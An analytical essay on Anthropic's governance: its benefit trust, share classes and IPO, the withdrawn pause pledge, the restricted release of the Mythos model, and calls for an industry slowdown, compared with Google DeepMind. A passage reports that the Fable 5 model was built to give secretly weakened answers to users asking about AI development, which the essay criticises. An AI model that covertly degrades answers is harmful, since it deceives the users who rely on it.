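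The public has no way to enforce the purpose of Anthropic's trust. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can sue to enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These parties would also gain the most if the trustees neglected the public. OpenAI's agreement with California gives the enforcement role to a public official.

### The trustees and what they know

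Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors by majority vote, and they must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, so one who antagonises the others may not be reappointed.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust had four trustees and one vacancy in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month. Membership changes quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme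 court, had joined, but he was not among the trustees in October.

None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic listed that field first among the trustees' areas of expertise when it announced the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A former central banker can probably tell when managers are hiding something or breaking a promise, but a non-specialist would find it harder to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was good enough. Stubbs, who sits on a panel of scientists that advises the US government on national security, may be the best placed to judge that.

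The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort would be clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Under its safety framework, Anthropic also sends the trustees reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI's outside directors had nothing like this before 2023. But Anthropic's own staff write the reports, so the trustees depend on management's evidence, much as OpenAI's safety committee does.

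### Electing directors is not deciding on a release

Press accounts disagree about how much the trust can stop. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressly denies in its prospectus that trustees have authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The accounts also disagree about releases. Sharma (2026) says in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the filing shows who can pause a release, but Stokel-Walker finds no clear answer about who has the final say.

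These accounts are easier to reconcile if the trust acts only through other people. Anthropic must warn the trustees before certain major steps. In the certificate that loops examined, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. A warning gives trustees time to press the directors they elected, who could then vote to stop the step, but it does not let the trustees block the step themselves. Directors also have to use their own judgment, so the trustees cannot simply instruct them to delay a launch.

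Two directors elected by the trust, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, sit on the board's safety and risk committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. They are probably the trust's closest link to a release decision. If management went ahead with a launch over their objections, they would need two more votes to stop it, assuming every seat was filled.

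### Five classes of shares

Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of stock. Anthropic describes their powers in the prospectus it filed in October.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
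| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which settles shareholder proposals and fills the three board seats that the trust does not. They can therefore win every general vote, but they cannot use that majority to fill the trust's four seats. Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

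Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, and investors holding preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The founders, with their majority, now decide all three seats. The listing therefore left the trust's formal powers unchanged, but outside investors lost the one seat they could fill by themselves.

The founders keep this control even if they sell or give away most of their shares. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, that their combined holdings are roughly a tenth of the company, and that each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90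 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow anyone trying to take over the board by buying shares.

Class N shares keep large suppliers from voting. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%. Google also competes with Anthropic, and if its shares had carried votes, it could have helped elect the people who supervise Anthropic's releases.

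### Replacing a director after a disputed release

Suppose Anthropic releases a model that the trustees think needed two more months of testing. All seven board seats are filled, and the directors voted four to three to allow the release. The trustees want to replace one of the four who supported it. Whether anyone can block the replacement depends on which seat that director holds.

The trust has no power over the three seats that general votes decide, such as the chief executive's, where only the founders' majority matters.

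If the seat is one of the trust's own, the trustees can usually act alone. The exception is the one of their four seats held by a "designated" director. When the trust picks this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the question to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Employees would presumably vote with their Class E shares. Poor judgment about a release is probably not misconduct, so in this example the committee could withhold approval.

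The designated seat matters a great deal because the trust fully controls three of the other seats and the founders control the other three. If the two sides split completely, the designated director has the deciding vote, and employees can decide who that is. This is probably what Mowshowitz means by writing that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. It also fits Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which in September described the employees' stock as a source of tie-breaking votes.

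Management has some influence over whether the question reaches employees. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic is one because the trust can elect most of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee, where she can help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice.

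The employee vote may still be better than the staff revolt at OpenAI, which came only after the board had acted. Anthropic's trustees could find out whether staff supported them before a new director took office. But the vote gives a formal role to people whose wealth depends on the company's success. If they side with management, the old director stays and the trust's three other directors remain in the minority.

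If the trustees win, the model will already have been out for weeks or months. The new board majority could tighten the rules for the next model or replace the chief executive. The trust can therefore influence a particular launch mainly if executives delay it to avoid a fight, and outsiders would have trouble seeing that.

### Can shareholders still end the trust?

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree to a change. The trustees and directors could also agree to one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, so that route should have closed in February 2026. A supermajority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a "failsafe" that protects stockholders, and said the required supermajority would grow as the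 technology became more powerful.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because of this termination clause. In their view, Anthropic still has a conflict between guardians and investors, but its investors can use the clause if the guardians do too much damage.

In October, loops looked for the override clause in the certificate of incorporation and did not find it. The certificate allowed the trust's stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several share classes consented. Loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. That is plausible but not certain. Morley and colleagues had written that the certificate, the trust agreement and related contracts all used the same amendment procedures. If the override is no longer in the certificate, Anthropic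 may have moved it or removed it.

Reports on the prospectus don't make clear whether a shareholder supermajority can still end the trust's power, or how large that majority would have to be. Lichtenberg writes that the trust's stock has no expiration date. But Anthropic also planned for that stock going away, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as KSL quotes the filing, so the trust's power can end in some circumstances. If someone not bound by the mission obtained the stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

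If the clause survived, its effect would depend on who counts as a shareholder. If the threshold were 75% of general votes, outside investors could never end the trust against the founders' wishes, because they hold at most 49.9%. The founders would need only about half of the remaining votes to end it, and their own Class A shares would supply some of those. The failsafe would then mainly protect the founders from the trustees. If every share counted equally, including Class N, the founders would have only about a tenth of the votes, and Amazon and Google could block a vote to end the trust with their combined 28%.

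The first possibility would weaken Fried and Reiter's reason for preferring Anthropic, because investors could leave only if the founders let them. It might do less harm to the trust's credibility with rivals, because the seven founders chose to create the trust and may be less likely than thousands of investors to end it for one profitable launch. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the trust is supposed to check. If Anthropic published the trust agreement, as loops proposes, rivals and investors could tell which of these possibilities is real.

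### What investors paid

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of $93.5 billion from the public offering, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold stock. On the same day, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought $26 billion of Class N shares at the same price.

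Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees, but Google and AMD had already promised some of this money. Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced the financing it had already agreed to provide by the same amount, and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counted towards an earlier promise. Excluding those two purchases, Anthropic gained a little over $100 billion.

The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported, up from $965 billion in a private round in May. After subtracting the new money, the value of the existing business had risen by about 40% in six months. Trading was volatile:

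| Moment | Share price | Compared with offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Opening on 19 November | about $111 | +34% |
| Close on 19 November | just over $97 | +17% |
| Close on 20 November | $88.91 | +7% |

*Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (Euronews, 2026) gives the opening figure. US share indexes hit seven-month lows on the day of the first close, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower valuation than Oreskovic's $1.5 trillion, even though the shares had risen. The two figures must use different share counts, since Oreskovic's includes stock that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

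The listing shows that a company with mission guardians can raise money on the scale that advanced AI requires. Anthropic sold more stock than any other company in history while telling buyers that they would have almost no control. Investors also accepted that Anthropic openly gave about 5% of the company, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, to charity through its own Public Benefit Fund.

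### The discount that a high price can hide

Like OpenAI's funding round in March, Anthropic's successful offering does not show that guardians cost investors nothing, because buyers were also paying for the company's growth and technology. If the trust made Anthropic 5% less valuable, an identical company without one would have sold for about $87 a share instead of $83. Both offerings would have looked successful, but the trust would have cost Anthropic's owners nearly $80 billion.

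The first days of trading also can't reveal a discount of that size. The share price fell 8% between the first and second closes, although the trust hadn't changed. An event study, which measures how a share price responds to a particular piece of news, would work better if Anthropic unexpectedly changed the trust and nothing else.

The founders' special share makes the comparison harder still, because investors were pricing founder control and the trust together. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that listed since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may not have caused the higher returns, because founders of very promising companies can more easily insist on keeping control. Returns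 would also be high if investors had paid too little at the listing because they disliked the arrangement.

Even a discount of zero could mean either that investors believe caution is good for business in the long run or that they expect the trust never to cost them anything. Anthropic's message to investors supports the second explanation. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to apply across the industry. An industry-wide delay costs a company much less than waiting alone, so investors who believed this message had little reason to demand a discount for unilateral restraint. The price is therefore a poor guide to the discount they would demand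 from a company that regularly held back profitable models alone, as Anthropic did for a time with its Mythos model.

### New money and new pressure

In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, a scholar of corporate governance, discuss the filing as an experiment. Morley and colleagues had already called the trust a "modest experiment" in 2023. Public shareholders can put little pressure on Anthropic by voting, but a falling share price could hurt it by making staff poorer and later fundraising more expensive.

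In the short term, the listing should make it easier for Anthropic to hold back a model. Mowshowitz put the company's cash before the listing at $131 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If a delayed model would have brought in a tenth of a quarter's revenue, waiting three months would cost about $1.7 billion in sales, less than 1% of the cash Anthropic had after the listing. Anthropic may still not want to wait, but a lack of cash would not be a plausible reason.

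Anthropic's longer-term commitments are much larger. Zinner reports a total of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The company ordered this capacity expecting to keep growing, so a long series of delayed releases could leave it with computers it cannot pay for. Some suppliers also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent. These rights give suppliers influence that their non-voting shares do not, though Zinner notes that having them does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

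Anthropic's mission may also hurt it politically. In his commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz discusses risks that include supply-chain risk, lawsuits, regulation and a reputation for caring too much about safety. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). No public evidence shows that the trust, or the directors it elected, made Anthropic refuse the government's terms, though an ordinary company might have accepted them to protect its sales. The founders may well have taken the same position without the trust or those directors, in which case the lost business resulted from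 the founders' convictions and not from the trust.

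## Anthropic's pause promise and the delayed release of Claude Mythos

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026. Six weeks later it withheld its best model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of what attackers might do with it. No rule required this, so the case can help show what restrains a release.

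### The promise and its escape clause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023 was the first safety framework at a leading AI company. Once a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. The policy said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not do so in time (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

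Anthropic hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching and that rivals would copy the policy. Both happened to some extent. In a post about the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) credits it with better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, part of the safeguards the company activated in May 2025. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic does not mention any time the policy made it pause.

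The promise was also weaker than it sounded. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. A conditional promise like this can help two cautious companies hold back as long as the other does, but it lapses once a rival rushes ahead. Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, say that many people nevertheless took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

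### Why Anthropic dropped it

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

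Anthropic had also found that it could not tell whether its models had crossed the thresholds. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. By the time such studies finished, stronger models were available. The highest safety levels might also have required protection against the most capable state hackers, and the research organisation RAND considers such protection "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that if crossing a threshold triggers a ruinous pause, a company has a reason not to admit crossing it.

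Since 2023 the board has had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*. Under that rule, the directors must have approved dropping the pause promise. Anthropic's post about the revision does not mention the trustees' advice. They may have agreed with the change, or they may have objected and been overruled, since the rule gave them no veto. The trust gained the right to fill a majority of board seats in the same month as the revision, so a new majority had little time to influence the decision. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy by 26 May.

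Many people who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic cannot. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to change the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He granted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably, or "binding ourselves to the mast", as he put it.

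Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but then warmed to it, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also point to easy commitments the company could have added, such as requiring the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. That requirement would have given the directors whom the trust elects a direct say in releases.

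In the three-company version of Qi's game, one company's withdrawal does not delay the first release, which supports Kaplan on that point. But the game leaves out the effect of a pause on governments, which Williams and Freund think could have been spurred to act by seeing that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Kaplan's argument is also about training, and it does not apply well to releases. A company that withholds a finished model protects the public from that model until someone else offers an equivalent, even if every rival keeps working.

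### Fifteen weeks from first use to public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos widely on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company had first spent 24 hours testing whether the model might damage its internal systems, a check it had never done before. In later tests, Mythos found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turned them into working attacks without human help.

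The public learned of the model in March through a data leak that Fortune reported. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos generally available. Instead it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, names Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and says that Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits. About 40 other organisations received access.

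*Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos when…*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some partners got the model well before 7 April and that Anthropic therefore missed its own deadline for publishing a risk discussion. Anthropic's policy requires that discussion when the company "publicly" deploys a much more capable model. Whether a private trial counts is debatable, and Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer makes such decisions.

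On 9 June Anthropic released an updated model in two versions. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, and everyone else could use Fable 5, which had filters. Fable either refused questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable as for Opus 4.8.

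In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company first had Mythos-class models in February and did not make them generally available until June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as holding the model back for four months, which roughly matches the dates.

| Period | Who could use the model | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February to 7 April | Anthropic's staff and some early partners | 6 weeks |
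| 7 April to 9 June | Glasswing partners and about 40 other organisations | 9 weeks |
| From 9 June | The public, with filters; vetted partners, with fewer limits | – |

The first two periods add up to 15 weeks, or about three and a half months. Not all of that was restraint, because the version staff received in February was an early one and any company tests a model before selling it. OpenAI took seven months to test GPT-4. A company in a hurry could perhaps have launched Mythos on 7 April, when Anthropic published its test results, so nine weeks is a better estimate of the voluntary delay. Even that may be slightly too long, because Anthropic used some of the time to improve the model. But "four months" understates the delay in one respect, because the public still did not get the model's cyber skills in June.

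The US government then shut off Fable 5 within a week of the launch. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) calls this a "White House shutdown", and *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) also describes it. By 26 June, the government had allowed some American companies to use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The weeks of access the public lost because of the government's intervention shouldn't count for or against Anthropic's governance.

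### Weakened answers about building AI

At launch, Fable 5 was also designed to give worse answers when users asked for help building highly capable AI, such as designing a system to train a large model. Users were not told when this happened. Anthropic had described the method in the model's system card, but a customer could not know whether a particular answer had been made worse.

AI developers were furious. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic quickly changed the practice, and Fable now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user in both cases.

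One argument for secrecy is that people who know a filter has caught them can reword the question until they get past it. But the hidden version of the restriction also misled people Anthropic had no reason to suspect, probably including safety researchers, who build and train models for their work. The restriction's purpose is also unclear, since it could slow down both dangerous AI research and Anthropic's competitors. *Behold Mythos!* compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding customers to write rival software on Windows.

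Public complaints led Anthropic to change this part of the release within days. The article's account of the reversal does not mention the trust or the board. If they reviewed the hidden restriction before launch, they allowed it.

### What caused the restraint

The safety framework did not require Anthropic to restrict Mythos. In a footnote to the system card, the company writes that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The main danger was cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that in the February revision Anthropic had removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as something to assess. The policy's remaining promises to delay apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos fell short of that level, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

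People in the forum discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* disagreed about the footnote. One reading is that the policy failed to stop the most dangerous model Anthropic had built. Another is that the policy covers different catastrophes and Anthropic handled this danger separately. On either reading, the policy did not hold Mythos back. It may still have helped indirectly, by giving Anthropic years of practice testing models for dangerous abilities before selling them.

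No direct evidence shows that the trust or the board caused the delay. The February policy still leaves release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with one exception. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a veto over a particular decision, which their power to elect directors does not. The veto is fragile, because the board can rewrite the policy after only consulting the trustees. It also did not apply to Mythos, since Anthropic had concluded, without any comparison to rivals, that catastrophic risks remained low.

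The system card's account of the release says only that "we decided" to give the model to a small number of partners. The trustees have published a commentary of about two pages at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). They wrote it after the release, so it can show what they think of the company's record, but to show that they influenced the release, they would have to publish advice or minutes from before 7 April.

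Amodei presents the delay as a management decision. He included it in a list of nine choices that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, all part of a strategy he calls a "race to the top". He thinks a company has to stay at the frontier for its good example to influence the others. He was answering a critic a month before Anthropic's stock market listing, so he had a reason to present the decision favorably. But his account fits the policy's division of powers, and the founders had held these views for years.

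A company interested only in profit might have restricted Mythos too. Mythos could break into operating systems and browsers, and Google, Apple and Microsoft make the leading ones. Google and Amazon were also among Anthropic's main suppliers and shareholders. Helping criminals attack these companies' customers would have badly hurt Anthropic's business, even without lawsuits. Anthropic has not named liability as a reason for the restriction, but its lawyers would have had to consider it, and the same law applies to companies without a trust.

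The restriction also had commercial advantages. Some observers suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The preview cost customers about twice as much as Fable 5 later did, which may mean that it was expensive to run and that Anthropic could not have served a large number of users anyway. Anthropic also kept using the model itself. In its report on the risks of misbehaviour by Mythos, the company says that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, so they could use it to build the next model while most competitors could not rent it.

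Even so, the delay probably hurt Anthropic. Bau (2026), in *Dario's weird race to the top*, recalls that OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 felt like theatre. Anthropic, by contrast, had paying customers waiting for a better model. Amodei thinks Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay lasted nine weeks, longer than a publicity stunt would have needed. The public release came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing, but Dianne Penn, a head of product management, told Nolan that the timing was due to greater confidence in the safeguards. Both the filing and the safeguards could have influenced the timing.

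The most likely explanation is that Anthropic's managers thought the danger was real, and that the commercial advantages made it cheaper for them to act on that belief. The trust may have helped by choosing directors who would tolerate lost sales, but that is a guess. OpenAI's behavior is weak evidence against the trust having played a large role. Albergotti and Smith reported that OpenAI also gave a new model only a limited release on 26 June. OpenAI has no such trust, so similar dangers, or pressure from the same government, may be enough to make a company with quite different governance restrict a release.

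### Who gained from the delay

Anthropic reports that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software. The company does not attribute all of them to Mythos or to the nine weeks of restricted release. The figure also counts flaws found, not flaws repaired, and users are protected only once a flaw is repaired. If defenders found flaws at a steady rate over the nine weeks, repairs took 60 days on average, and each open flaw had the same chance of being repaired on any given day, only about 38% of the flaws would have been fixed by the end of that period. The true repair time could be much shorter or longer, and the benefit of the delay depends heavily on it.

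Defenders could also have found many of these flaws with a public model, and more defenders would have been looking. The restriction gave those with access time to work before attackers had the same tool. That time is valuable mainly when these defenders maintain widely used software. A repair to a popular browser, for example, protects every hospital that installs the update, including hospitals outside Glasswing. Choosing partners such as the Linux Foundation was therefore a sensible way to benefit organizations that did not have the model.

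However, neither the hospital nor a small software company could use Mythos to check its own systems. This fits Commey's concern that restrictions hold back poorly resourced defenders the most. Glasswing also favoured large companies over small competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, received a tool that most of their rivals could not buy. The terms of access limited this advantage, since partners were supposed to use the model only for cybersecurity.

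Everyone else waited nine weeks for a model that was much better at programming and research. Most of their uses would probably have been harmless, given how few Fable sessions later triggered the filters. In hindsight, releasing a filtered model in April might have been the best policy, but Anthropic says the stronger safeguards were not ready by then. Outsiders cannot check whether more staff could have finished them sooner, which would have given the public the benefits earlier at little extra risk. Penn also expected the filters to block some innocent requests at first.

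Rivals caught up within months. OpenAI's warning about Astra came four months after the Glasswing announcement, and in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. If these were the first models to come close, the nine-week restriction covered about half of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and a third of its lead over GLM. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that such skills take six to seven months to reach models that anyone can download. Defenders therefore had roughly half a year to repair what Mythos could find before similar abilities appeared in models that could not be recalled. The restriction probably did more good than harm, because even a few weeks' head start matters a lot for software used by billions of people, but a count of repairs by date would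 make that judgement much firmer.

### Slowing down together

In its system card for Mythos, Anthropic called it "alarming" that the world was heading for superhuman AI without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

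In November Amodei published a plan for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The waiting period would limit companies' internal use of new models, which the Mythos restriction barely did. Anthropic kept the model from the public for 15 weeks but let its own staff use it widely after a 24-hour check.

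The companies also need a way to measure what they are limiting. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI exceeds human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied four days later that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published by Anthropic). The disagreement matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's game, companies stop together only if each can quickly see that the other has stopped.

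Competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to an Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A court might take the general worry seriously because, in the worked example from Qi's model, two companies that both wait earn a quarter more than they would in the race. An agreement that protects the public can therefore also enrich the companies that make it, as a cartel does.

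Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that made every company wait would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

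Such a law has powerful opponents. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Some people who want regulation distrust Anthropic's version of it. After a draft bill by the company leaked in October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Williams and Freund had already argued that if one company cannot solve the problem alone, Anthropic must, by its own reasoning, push harder for strong rules.

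Without a law requiring it, Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. Under the February policy, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. It will also wait if every competitor with such a model can already make that case and Anthropic has yet to match their precautions. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind.

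## Google, Meta and xAI: releases without mission guardians

Anthropic's managers might have held back Mythos even without a trust overseeing them. Google, Meta and xAI give some idea of what companies do without one. All three are conventional for-profit companies controlled by their founders, whom neither investors nor an outside guardian can overrule. The comparison is rough because Google and Meta pay for AI out of advertising profits that OpenAI and Anthropic lack, and that alone could explain some differences in how they release models.

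### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, because most of their shares carry ten votes each. In 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for about £400 million, which put it under Page and Brin's control. DeepMind's founders, including Demis Hassabis, had asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Google agreed but never published the names of the board's members.

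DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to regain some legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that their proposals included a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. It was covering DeepMind's losses and had forgiven £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt, so it had little reason to give up control.

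The main weakness of DeepMind's founders was that they were bargaining after the sale to Google. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their mission guardians early, so later investors could either accept those terms or not invest. In return for selling, DeepMind got a parent company with plenty of cash, which Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes as the one thing OpenAI and Anthropic are still scrambling for.

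Google later loosened its restrictions on military work. In February 2025 it removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons from its published principles, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that more than 580 employees signed a letter of protest. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen, and calls the outcome "a cautionary tale". But a mission guardian might not have prevented the Pentagon deal, since OpenAI has one and signed a similar agreement.

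In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind and became its chairman, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Some engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing its independence, while Google said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. A month later Hassabis backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but he no longer managed the people who would have had to carry it out.

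### Google's caution before ChatGPT

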